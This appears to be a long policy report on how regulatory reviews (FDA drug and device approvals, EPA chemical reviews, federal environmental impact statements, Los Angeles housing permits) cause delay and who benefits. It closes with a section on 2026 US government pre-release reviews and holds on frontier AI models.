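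E-cigarette makers might have gained up to a year of sales from even a hopeless application. *FDA's Progress on Review of Tobacco Product Applications* (Zeller, 2021) reports that products already on sale could stay there for up to a year of review if the company applied by the court's deadline, though FDA could still take action against them. Oklo had no such motive, since it couldn't build its reactor without a licence. In chemical reviews, a suspension protects EPA's record on deadlines, while the delay may help companies that sell existing chemicals. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* reports that some manufacturers said slow reviews could give those chemicals an advantage over potentially safer new ones. But makers of existing chemicals don't control EPA's clock, so any benefit to them doesn't show that they caused the delay.

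It is easier to suspect a company of filing an incomplete application strategically when the rules specified the missing item before it filed. The rules had specified the environmental assessment that was missing for 4.5 million e-liquids. They specified less clearly the data EPA wanted on new chemicals after 2016, so chemical companies deserve more benefit of the doubt. The 30-month rule for generic drugs makes a similar distinction by excusing a company when the requirements changed after it filed.

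A gap in an application is more suspicious when it recurs after the regulator has clearly described it. Among the HIV drug applications, 44 percent of those that received one complete response letter received a second. Manufacturing and chemistry accounted for 44 percent of the reasons in first letters, 37 percent in second letters and 60 percent in third letters. This could mean that companies kept sending the same inadequate answer, or that they fixed one fault and FDA found another in the same broad category. Oklo's three rounds on the same accident topic are similarly ambiguous, because the records would look much the same whether the company couldn't answer the question or the regulator kept asking for more. Comparing successive letters would help, and FDA's new database should make that possible for some drugs.

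The public counts also leave out who first proposed a suspension or a withdrawal. In the dispute over Yuba County's dams, that information came out only because emails became evidence. EPA counts a notice as withdrawn whether the company lost interest or a reviewer had told it to expect a refusal.

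## Studies of delay in environmental and building permits

Agency records show how long applications wait, but rarely what the waiting costs. In construction, researchers can sometimes measure this cost because land has a market price and some of it is sold with permits already approved. The best estimates come from housing in Los Angeles. The evidence on federal environmental review is nationwide, but it consists mostly of counts of years, pages and lawsuits, so researchers can't easily separate the effects of a slow review from those of a difficult project.

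### How long federal reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives official durations for 1,903 impact statements. The Council, a White House office, measures each duration from the agency's notice that it will write a statement to the publication of the final version.

| Year finished | Median duration | Finished within two years |
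|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Review times vary widely around the medians. From 2010 to 2024, agencies finished 118 statements within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A few very long reviews raise the mean, so critics who cite the mean and defenders who cite the median can both be right. For 2021 to 2024, the median time to the final statement was 2.4 years, but the mean time to the agency's decision on the project, which comes later, was 3.8 years.

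The two-year limit that Congress set in June 2023 can't explain much of the improvement, most of which had come by 2021. Half the statements finished in 2024 took at least 26 months, so agencies had begun them before the limit existed. The Council credits a series of reforms and extra spending on permitting, but acknowledges that figures based on finished statements won't reflect the full effect of recent reforms for several more years.

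The official figures also leave out any work done before the notice. An agency that spends a year on studies and then publishes its notice will look a year faster than one that publishes first. The statutory deadline has a similar weakness, because an agency has some control over when the clock starts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), as it then stood, started the two years at the earliest of several events, including the agency's own finding that it needed a statement and its notice to an applicant that an application was complete. It is not known whether agencies have moved work ahead of the clock since 2023, and this can't be determined from durations counted from the notice.

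New York City's formal land-use clock starts only after the city certifies an application. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, notes that environmental review and the steps before certification often take nearly two years.

The 2023 law also limits an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project. Citations and appendices don't count, so an agency can meet the limit by moving material into appendices. In July 2025 Congress let project sponsors pay 125 percent of a review's expected cost to get a shorter deadline. The agency then has one year to finish an impact statement or 180 days to finish an environmental assessment, but the law doesn't approve the project if the agency is late.

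### Lawsuits and the length of documents

Estimates of how often opponents sue differ by a factor of more than 100. Defenders of the Act cite a rate of 0.22 percent of decisions. In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) studied 355 large projects for which agencies had completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found that opponents sued over 28 percent of them before development. The share was nearly two-thirds for solar projects, half for pipelines and 38 percent for wind projects.

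Both figures can be right because the lower one is a share of all reviews and the higher one is a share of those that require a full statement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* points out that the lower rate includes a vast number of routine exemptions that nobody would sue over, such as those for hiring staff. If one review in 100 requires a full statement and opponents sue over 28 percent of those, these suits alone affect about 0.3 percent of all reviews. The higher figure is the relevant one for the developer of a pipeline or a solar farm.

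The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the review was published. The Institute, a think tank that favours permitting reform, concludes that these lawsuits mainly serve as a form of delay.

That claim is somewhat stronger than the figures support. The 4.2 years include the time before anyone sued, and a lawsuit doesn't stop work on a project unless a court orders it to. The sample also leaves out cases that ended before an appeal. But a developer who needs to borrow may still have to wait for the ruling, because lenders are reluctant to finance a project that could lose its permit.

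Cape Wind, a planned offshore wind farm in Massachusetts, shows how delay can end a project that the government has approved. According to the Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, its developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits, but after six years of litigation, investors gave up and utilities cancelled their contracts to buy the power. The developer had lost $100 million of his own money. The veto therefore came from the project's opponents rather than a regulator. This is an extreme case, and the Institute, which campaigns for reform, had reason to choose it.

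If lawsuits are this costly, an agency might write longer documents to protect itself. Statements have grown since the 1970s. Bennon and Wilson note that state highway departments drafted 423 in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, puts the median at 490 pages in 2016 and 312 in 2019. The Center for Growth and Opportunity gives an average of more than 1,000 pages, but a few very long documents can raise an average far above the median.

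Some evidence suggests that a slow, thorough review protects an agency in court. R Street reports that agencies spending longer on their documents tend to win more often, and that the Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson found that energy sectors with more private finance had shorter reviews and more lawsuits than transport. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the document. The Forest Service manages land that people have fought over for decades, and opponents might sue over a large solar farm no matter how long its impact statement was.

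The Supreme Court tried to change these incentives in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate, partly because it said too little about oil drilling and refining elsewhere. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway. Five of them held that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study, and that a flawed statement doesn't by itself justify cancelling an approval. They also said that intrusive court rulings had led agencies to write ever longer statements for fear of lawsuits.

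It's too early to say whether the ruling has changed what agencies write. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner counted 32 appeals-court decisions under the Act in 2025, compared with an average of 23 a year from 2006 to 2024. Most of the 2025 cases probably began before the Supreme Court ruled, so the increase doesn't show that the ruling failed. Agencies were already winning most appeals, so a larger effect would come from opponents deciding not to sue, or from agencies trusting the courts enough to write less. Neither would show up quickly in a count of decisions.

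### What developers pay to skip the wait

Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, use land prices in Los Angeles County to estimate the cost of permitting. A landowner there can take a building plan through the whole permitting process and then sell the land with the permits attached. The buyer still has to pay for construction, so the extra price over land without permits is roughly what the buyer will pay to avoid getting them. Comparing projects that got permits quickly with projects that got them slowly is a poor way to measure the cost of delay, because the slow ones may have been harder to build.

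The researchers collected property listings from 1995 to 2024 covering 95,724 parcels. A language model read the agents' descriptions to determine which parcels had permits, and human reviewers agreed with 92 percent of its "fully approved" labels. The researchers then looked at parcels that were listed more than once. Suppose an empty lot is listed at $400,000 without permits and later at $660,000 with them. If prices for lots that never got permits rose by 10 percent over the same period, this lot would have reached $440,000 without permits, so the premium for having them is 50 percent.

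They found the same 50 percent premium for vacant land, with a standard error of five percentage points. The typical premium was about $48 per square foot of land, or 36 percent of the cost of construction. Because the method compares each lot with itself, a better view or a flatter site can't explain the result. A neighbourhood's growing popularity could, but controlling for local trends lowered the estimate by only about six percentage points. Prices also didn't rise unusually until about two years before approval, when sellers began to mention in listings that permits were in progress.

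Their model divides the premium into two parts:

premium = r/q + c/q

Here r is the developer's yearly discount rate, q is the chance of getting the permit in any given year, and c is the yearly cost of pursuing it as a share of the raw land's value. The first term is the cost of waiting and the second is the cost of the paperwork and other effort. If r is 10 percent, q is one in three and c is 6 percent, waiting adds 30 percentage points and effort adds 18, for a premium of 48 percent.

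To estimate how much of the premium comes from waiting, Soltas and Gruber measured how much time a permit saves. About 35 percent of buyers of land without permits finished building within four years, and the rate was 8 to 12 percentage points higher for similar land with permits. At a 10 percent discount rate, the time and risk saved would justify a premium of 27 or 45 percent, depending on which differences between projects they controlled for. Waiting therefore accounts for at least half of the premium and possibly nearly all of it. This estimate is weaker than the price comparison because it compares different properties, and fast builders may be more likely to buy land with permits.

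The 50 percent premium reflects more than procedural friction. The buyer also gets architectural and engineering work, which costs about 12.6 percent of the raw land's value and which a developer would partly need even without a permit requirement. That work could account for up to a quarter of the premium. A permit can also resolve uncertainty about the site, such as whether it is contaminated. The premium was higher in areas with more lead pollution, and the researchers estimate that reduced uncertainty could explain up to 40 percent of the premium. But buyers must build the approved design to keep the permits, which lowers the land's value to anyone with other plans.

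Soltas and Gruber also estimate that permitting accounts for about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in Los Angeles. In their model, competing developers bid up the price of approved land until it equals that gap. If unapproved land costs $100 and approved land costs $150, permitting accounts for $50, or a third of the gap. The other two-thirds reflects zoning limits and the scarcity of good locations, which faster permits wouldn't change.

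### Approval times and the supply of homes

In *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, Gabriel and Kung (2024) asked how many more homes Los Angeles would have if approvals were faster. They followed 2,677 apartment projects that received permits between 2010 and 2022. Approval took 652 days on average, and construction took another 863 for finished projects.

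The researchers were careful about when to start counting. The Florence Towne Apartments, a 51-unit affordable project, spent 323 days with the building department. But the developer had applied for planning approval almost five months earlier, so the full approval time was 465 days. Using only the building department's records would have left out nearly a third of that time.

Gabriel and Kung modelled approval and construction times separately. They estimated that cutting every project's approval time by 25 percent, with construction time unchanged, would have increased the number of homes finished by November 2022 by 8,478, or 11.9 percent. Developers had already started these homes, so many would have been built later anyway.

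The second part of the study finds that, across the city's 15 council districts, developers started more projects where recent approvals had been quicker and more predictable. Including this effect raised the estimated gain from 11.9 percent, for homes already started, to 33.0 percent. The larger estimate is much less certain, because a district that welcomes housing may both approve it faster and attract more of it for other reasons. *So Many Forms, So Few Homes*, a summary by the pro-housing group California YIMBY, reports that a later version of the paper gives 13.5 percent for homes already started and 24.6 percent for both effects together, which roughly halves the implied effect on new projects.

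Some projects need a discretionary vote by a public body, while others qualify for a permit "by right" if they follow the written rules. Larger and more complicated projects are more likely to need a vote, so simply comparing approval times for the two groups is misleading. *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (2022), by Michael Manville and colleagues, addressed this by studying a Los Angeles programme that let many large projects near public transport go by right. Among roughly 350 projects permitted from January 2018 to March 2020, by-right projects received permits 28 percent faster, after adjusting for the project and its neighbourhood. Their approval times also varied less.

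The researchers acknowledge some selection bias, and the medians suggest that it matters. Manville, in *By Transit, By-Right*, an earlier brief on the same programme, gives these figures:

| | By right | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the programme | 434 days | 487 days |
| Outside the programme | 492 days | 731 days |

The gap in waiting time between projects that need a vote and those that don't is 239 days outside the programme and 53 days inside it. Some of the 239-day gap may come from the kinds of projects that need a vote rather than from the vote itself. Even the fastest group typically took more than a year, so most of the wait remained when rules replaced discretion.

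Faster permits don't necessarily lead to more building, since developers also need a site, a loan and tenants who can afford the rent. Soltas and Gruber cite a 2025 study by Stephanie Kestelman which found that the city's latest permitting reforms had little apparent effect on construction.

### Other causes of delay

Defenders of environmental review argue that it gets blamed for delays that have other causes. They point out that few projects face the full process. About 99 percent of federal reviews are exemptions or short assessments, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally defends regulation, concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* cites earlier research which found that renewable-energy projects got through review faster than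 the average project and spent much of their development time outside the formal process.

The share of short reviews is weak evidence about large projects, for the same reason that the 0.22 percent litigation rate is. The evidence on what happens outside the review is more persuasive. In Gabriel and Kung's data, a project that needed a new underground electrical connection took 69 days longer to approve and 176 days longer to build. Across all the homes affected, these connections accounted for almost as much delay as the planning approval requirement. The city's power utility installs them, so a deadline for planners wouldn't shorten that wait.

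Developers cause some of the delay. *Cleared for Construction* (2026), a study of cities in Wisconsin, found that the median project in Brookfield took 467 days from first plans to building permit. Brookfield requires two public bodies to approve nearly every project, and cities with more layers of review tended to be slower. But those 467 days also include time after zoning approval when many developers were still arranging finance. In federal reviews, too, work may stop because the sponsor runs short of money or changes the design. The Council on Environmental Quality couldn't subtract these pauses because agencies hadn't consistently recorded them.

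Thin staffing is a plausible cause of delay, but these studies don't isolate its effect. The Council's figures improved while the government was spending more on permitting, but Congress and the agencies were also changing the rules in those years. The split between waiting and effort in Los Angeles suggests that extra reviewers would mainly shorten the wait, which accounts for at least half of the premium, but wouldn't reduce the number of documents a developer has to prepare.

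Review can also improve a project, and *Cleared for Construction* accepts that public comment and design review sometimes do. Bennon and Wilson think that having to study environmental harm probably leads agencies to do somewhat less of it, though they say the effect is hard to quantify. The Breakthrough Institute infers from the agencies' high win rate that lawsuits seldom change a review, but the review itself could still have been useful, since an agency may have moved a road or dropped a damaging option before anyone sued.

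The housing studies don't measure the benefits of review. The 50 percent premium is what a developer would pay to avoid the process, which is different from what the public would gain from abolishing it. If a review prevents a building from flooding its neighbours, the price of the land reflects the developer's cost but not the neighbours' benefit.

### The projects missing from the records

Most data on delay cover only projects that got through and omit those that dropped out, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose five developers apply for permits and their reviews would take one, two, three, four and five years. The median is three years. If developers give up after three and a half years, only the three shortest reviews are finished, and the recorded median falls to two years even though no review was faster.

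The main sources all leave out some projects that never finished review. The Council on Environmental Quality omits statements that it knows agencies withdrew or cancelled. Gabriel and Kung's data include only projects that received a permit, and they excluded permits that had closed or expired. Bennon and Wilson studied only projects with a finished statement, and fewer than half of those were built and operating when they wrote. The Council of Economic Advisers gives median permitting times for large apartment projects that range from 7.5 months in Boston to 33 months in San Francisco. It warns that these figures may understate the burden because they exclude projects that never won approval.

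A time window can have the same effect. The Council on Environmental Quality cites an average of 9.6 months for environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation both started and finished between 2021 and 2023. That group leaves out any assessment that took more than three years. The Council suggests instead following all the statements begun in a given year, including those still unfinished. In *Delay Tactics*, Jacobson and Ohl are studying what happens to projects after long reviews. Their early results from Los Angeles link longer planning approval to fewer completed projects.

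Land prices avoid some of this bias. A buyer offers less for land without permits because the permits may never arrive, so the premium for permitted land reflects the risk of failure as well as the expected wait. But land prices can't be used to estimate how many buildings developers would have proposed under a faster process. As the earlier formula for abandonment showed, a long enough review can make a firm drop a project before filing anything.

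Shortening the wait is one way to find such projects. In December 2022 the mayor of Los Angeles ordered city departments to approve fully affordable housing within 60 days instead of roughly a year. According to Propmodo's *The Permit Shortcut That’s Rebooting Affordable Housing Development*, developers proposed more than 42,300 affordable homes in the next two years, and the city approved about three-quarters of them. Gabriel and Kung had counted 17,316 affordable homes in all the projects permitted over the previous 13 years.

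The comparison exaggerates the effect because it measures proposals against projects that already had permits. Some developers may also have switched from ordinary apartments to affordable ones to qualify for the fast track. Still, an increase this large suggests the old records left out many projects developers were willing to propose. The city made the fast track permanent in December 2025, according to CoStar News' *Los Angeles order speeding apartment development becomes law* (2025). Financing and construction costs, as well as permits, will affect how many of the approved homes get built.

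## Evidence on who gains from slow review

The fast track in Los Angeles drew in developers who had stayed out under the slower process. Firms already in a market may gain when rivals stay out, which is a reason to suspect that they want slow reviews, but showing that they cause the delays is much harder.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's intent and action. They say that anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in a way that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change hard enough to explain an appreciable part of it. Carpenter suggests in the online magazine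 ProMarket that the statutes Congress has passed can serve as a measure of the public interest.

This rules out much of the usual evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. He predicted that the new commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected. Showing that a rule benefits large firms is not enough either, since almost any rule benefits somebody.

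Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss real cases, because it is hard to document what a company intended. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. Evidence of capture is therefore not by itself a reason to abolish a review.

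### Why large drug companies wait less

FDA approves drugs from large companies faster than drugs from small ones. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examines why, using data on 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. Most earlier studies had covered only approved drugs, and including unapproved ones more than doubled the estimated advantage of large firms. After 15 months, FDA had approved over 40 percent of the drugs from companies with the highest sales and 15 percent of those from small companies.

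Carpenter's stopping model predicts that a reviewer will need less time for a firm it already knows, and the data support this. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect approval roughly three months sooner. Familiarity alone accounted for 30 to 55 percent of the large-firm advantage, and familiarity and pressure from patients together accounted for as much as 70 percent.

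The researchers found little sign that political influence explained the rest. Foreign firms, which can't contribute directly to US election campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than American firms. Older companies, which have had more time to build connections, waited longer than younger ones. Some estimates linked lobbying to faster approval, but the link mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for past submissions.

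That doesn't completely clear the large companies. The lobbying figures cover only 1997 and 1998, although the drugs spanned two decades. The paper also suggests that large firms may be better at forming alliances with patient groups, or even at setting up front groups, so some of the apparent pressure from patients may have started with a company. Because the data begin when a company submits a drug, they can't show whether large firms had helped make the process so demanding that smaller ones never applied.

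### First drugs and first devices

The first drug for a disease tends to get through review faster than the ones that follow. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, examined 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 that FDA later approved. A drug one standard deviation later in the order, on a logarithmic scale, took 3.6 months longer. The pattern depended much more on the disease than on the company, which fits Carpenter's explanation that pressure from patients eases after the first approval. The first company benefits because its rivals wait longer, even if their drugs are better, and it doesn't have to influence FDA for this to happen. Zucker also co-wrote the 2004 study, and the two samples overlap, so the studies don't independently confirm each other.

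Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found the opposite for medical devices. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

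Review times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the extra time seems to go on working out what evidence to ask for, rather than understanding new technology. The pioneer waits while the FDA works this out, and its competitors benefit from the result.

Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* attributes this to the delay, but Stern says only that the pattern is consistent with higher costs for firms short of money. Even if delay is the cause, large companies don't clearly gain from it, because they face the same uncertainty when they go first, and small companies that follow get the same shorter review. Stern's results are a good reason to publish guidelines earlier, but they include no evidence that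 any company tried to keep the FDA from publishing them.

### Petitions against generic drugs

Brand-name drug companies can slow a rival more directly by filing a citizen petition, which anyone may use to ask FDA to act on a concern about a drug. As an example of the intended use, Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's petition over the risk of spinal fractures from an osteoporosis drug. But most petitions about pending generic drugs come from the brand-name manufacturers. They typically question whether the body absorbs the generic at the same rate as the brand-name version, or ask FDA to require more tests.

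These petitions rarely succeed. Carrier (2018), in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, reports from an earlier study with Carl Minniti that FDA denied 92 percent of such petitions filed from 2011 to 2015, and 98 percent of those filed within six months of when a patent or another exclusive right expired. Bayer filed one about its contraceptive device Mirena a day before the patent ran out.

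A petition that will almost certainly fail can still be worth filing. Suppose it costs $500,000 to prepare, and the company earns an extra $1 million for each day without a generic competitor. If the petition has only a 2 percent chance of causing a 100-day delay, its expected value is $2 million, or four times its cost. (These numbers are invented.)

The denial rate doesn't show how often petitions cause delay, because the generic might not have been ready anyway. To address this problem, Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, collected 1,790 petitions filed from 2000 to 2012, picked out those that could delay a generic, and matched them with the relevant applications. They chose petitions by topic, without judging their merits. They also noticed that a petition can be granted without changing anything, because many ask FDA to require tests that it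 already requires. In one reply, about a drug that prevents blood clots, FDA granted the request "to the extent it is consistent with our current policies".

In a later article, *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour "Citizen Petitions"*, Feldman identified four petitions out of 249 that were highly likely to have been the last obstacle to a generic drug. Healthcare Brew puts the cost of those four at $1.9 billion, an average of nearly $500 million each. Four is probably a minimum, since a petition could also slow a review without being the last obstacle.

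FDA's own count is also low, at ten delayed approvals from 2008 to 2015. Carrier objects that FDA doesn't count a delay if it answers the petition within its 150-day legal limit, even if it would have approved the generic sooner without the petition. FDA has often denied a petition and approved the generic at about the same time. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the petition held up the generic, or whether FDA had already decided to deny the petition and waited to announce it so that the brand-name company had less opportunity to sue before the generic was approved.

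Congress tried to stop the abuse in 2007 by allowing FDA to delay a generic because of a petition only when public health required it, and by setting a deadline for FDA's answer. FDA may also dismiss a petition quickly if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face. By 2018 FDA had never used that power, because it is hard to establish a company's main purpose from a document about drug safety. Petitions increased after the law took effect. *Anticompetitive Behaviors* (2026), a brief from Arnold Ventures, which campaigns for lower drug prices, still lists them among the industry's tactics.

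### Too much information

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought its first case over citizen petitions in 2017. It accused the drug company ViroPharma of sending FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug, more than any company had sent about one product. The Commission alleged that the filings had no supporting clinical data and delayed a generic at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. These are the Commission's allegations rather than a court's findings. FDA has complained to Congress that answering repeated petitions about the same drug takes staff away from other work.

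The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a broader version of this problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). When a US agency writes a rule, it must consider the comments it receives, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important one. Little stops a company from sending thousands of pages. Agency staff have to work through them all, while public-interest groups with less money may fall behind and drop out. The company gains influence this way even if everything it submits is true, because few others can afford to read it.

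A long submission doesn't prove bad intent, since a complicated question may need one. It also matters who sent it. A company that needs FDA approval usually has little reason to overload reviewers with documents, because that would delay its own product. Its competitor does have a reason, and so does an applicant whose product will be approved by default if reviewers run out of time.

### Fees from the companies under review

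Drug companies pay for much of the review of their own products, which many critics regard as an obvious conflict of interest. But the fees also paid for extra reviewers, who helped speed up approvals. Device makers have had a similar arrangement since 2002, which Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* describes as steep fees in exchange for a promise of faster decisions.

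There is good evidence that the fees give the industry a say in how FDA works. FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay the fees and must regularly submit its budgets to them, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute, which favours stronger regulation of technology companies, acknowledges that the fees give FDA adequate resources for reviews but considers this accountability to industry a significant weakness.

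Claiming that the fees change decisions about particular drugs goes a step further. According to Harvard Magazine, many critics of the industry believe its financial influence has let unsafe drugs reach the market. Carpenter blames the legislation, which tried to balance safety against speed, rather than any single culprit.

If the fees had bought favours for the biggest companies, the large-firm advantage should have grown after 1992. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues found that it was almost the same before and after, and Zucker found that the advantage of early drugs didn't change either. But a significant part of the large-firm advantage after 1992 remained when the 2004 study accounted for familiarity and mergers, and the study doesn't explain why. Fees might also have made the FDA more lenient towards every company, which a comparison of large and small firms wouldn't detect.

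Replacing the fees with public money would remove the conflict of interest, but only if Congress provided enough of it. If it didn't, reviews would slow again, and companies with enough cash to wait would suffer least.

### When industry wants a faster or weaker review

Companies can also gain by weakening a review. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They think much of the recent concern about capture is about this kind. In one of their examples, two federal banking regulators decided in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

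Drug-review deadlines could be an example of corrosive capture. The industry helps negotiate them, and drugs approved just before a deadline have had more safety problems. But patients also wanted faster reviews, and Congress voted for the deadlines and has repeatedly renewed them. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to be capture when elected legislators approve it than when a regulator starts it. To show corrosive capture, we would need evidence that companies sought the deadlines because they expected laxer reviews, not just quicker answers.

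Eli Lilly reportedly asked FDA for a shorter completeness check under the voucher programme, and FDA partly granted the request. This is the clearest record of a company's action, but it is only one case, and Lilly may have been confident that its file was complete.

Approval by default would give applicants a more powerful tool, because anything that slowed the reviewer would help them. Until 2016, US chemical makers could start production after 90 days unless EPA intervened, and EPA made formal decisions on only about a fifth of submissions. Many submissions can therefore pass without a decision under such a default, but this doesn't show that the industry obtained the rule for that purpose or that companies tried to overwhelm EPA's reviewers.

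### Capture or the cost of being small

Citizen petitions come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition. Congress made the public interest fairly clear in 2007 when it said petitions should not delay generics unless public health required it. In the four cases Feldman identified, the FDA denied the petition, so patients probably lost access to a cheaper drug for no good reason. The companies' actions are also on record because the petitions are public documents.

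Four cases over many years don't establish a consistent shift in policy, though the ViroPharma filings would be a strong example of repeated action if the Commission's account is right. FDA also rejected nearly all the petitions, so its staff were not siding with the brand-name companies, which used a procedure that FDA was obliged to follow. This is weak capture at most. FDA needs an easier way to dismiss bad petitions that still lets Public Citizen and others raise real concerns.

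Fixed costs are enough to explain most of the other findings. If a review costs $2 million regardless of firm size, a company expecting $100 million in sales spends 2 percent of that on it, and a company expecting $4 million spends half. The small company may well give up, even though the large one has done no lobbying. The same reasoning would apply to complaints that the 2026 US framework for AI releases favours large developers.

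*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that these costs matter. When the FDA moved some types of medical device to a lighter form of review, innovation in those types increased compared with others, most of all among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. The study shows that the stricter review had been keeping small firms out, but not that larger firms had arranged it. Rogers also notes that the case for intensive review is weaker for established devices, such as soft contact lenses, than for risky new ones.

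Large firms don't always benefit from slow review either. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that a device's patent runs from the date of filing, so each extra month of assessment means one less month of protected sales. It cites a model in which three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort aimed at the European market by about 13 percent. An established company with a new product may therefore want a fast review for itself and a slow one for its competitors.

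A review that keeps small firms out may also be worth having. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours less regulation, cites a study finding that 47 percent of the drug-coated stents for heart attacks on sale in Europe were not available in the US at the same time. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used differences between European and US device rules to weigh the harm from such delays against what buyers learn from stricter testing. They could not distinguish US policy from the policy that would most benefit buyers and sellers combined.

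## US government holds on AI model releases in 2026

Congress has never required AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the US government kept new models from two companies off the general market. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew Fable 5 for 19 days. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers for 13 days.

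As in a drug or permit review, it matters whether the government published a standard for a complete submission, whether the review had a time limit and what happened by default if it ran out, and whether the developer got written reasons and a way to appeal.

Officials were mainly worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers can use such a model to break into systems, though defenders can also use it to repair them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested some new models by agreement with their developers, but the department had no formal role in deciding when they were released.

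### The draft order of May

By May, the White House had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe a leaked version in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passed a classified threshold. The developer could then give officials and selected "trusted partners" a 90-day window to look for weaknesses before the public release. Taking part was voluntary.

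President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

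A 90-day window would also have been hard to staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at once with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do the work the administration had planned for it.

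### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cuts the window to at most 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the classified threshold, and the government helps developers choose the trusted partners. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

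The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. It also gives the NSA no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so that first step resembles an untimed completeness check. However, a developer is free to release its model without waiting for the decision.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Section 5 also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a company whose 30 days stretched to 60 couldn't sue under the order.

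The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part in the review, or that the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money for the reviews.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

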